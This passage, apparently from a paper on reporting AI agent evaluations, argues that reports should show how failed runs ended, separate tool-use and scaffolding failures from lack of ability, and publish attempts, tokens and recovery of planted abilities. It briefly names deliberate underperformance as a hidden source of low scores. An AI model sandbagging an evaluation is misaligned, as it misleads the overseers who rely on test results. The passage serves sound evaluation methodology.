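Reports should also say how the failed runs ended. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), which tests ways of shortening an agent's record of its earlier work, separates runs that reached a time or step limit from runs in which the agent submitted a wrong answer. *MorpheusAI* (2026) reports that when agents built computer models of living tissue, only 4 of 225 runs with GPT-6.1 Sol and none of 375 with the smaller GPT-6 Luna reached the four-hour limit. A reader can tell from these figures that a longer limit would have made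 almost no difference.

Other failures have little to do with the model's ability. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), errors in using tools account for more than half of failed tasks in many evaluations. The model may cause some of these errors, but others come from a poor fit between the model and the software around it. In one evaluation, the test instructions called for the agent to abstain in some cases, while the surrounding software encouraged it to return as much information as possible. The score alone doesn't show whether a failure came from such a conflict or from a lack of ability.

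The 26% upper limit in the table accounts for bad luck in ten runs, but not for poor prompts, faulty tools or deliberate underperformance. The results for planted abilities in the last row show such losses. With ten independent attempts at each model, the test should have found the ability in about 33 of the 50 models.

Rix and colleagues recommend summarizing a survey by publishing the number of stars detected in each cell and the best estimate of their density. Anyone can then work out the range of densities that the data allow, using the effective volume to set limits for cells where no stars were detected. An evaluator could similarly publish the number of attempts at each task, the tokens used in each run, how each run ended, and the share of planted abilities that the test recovered. Readers who disagreed with the evaluator's assumptions about unfinished runs could then recalculate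 the result using their own.
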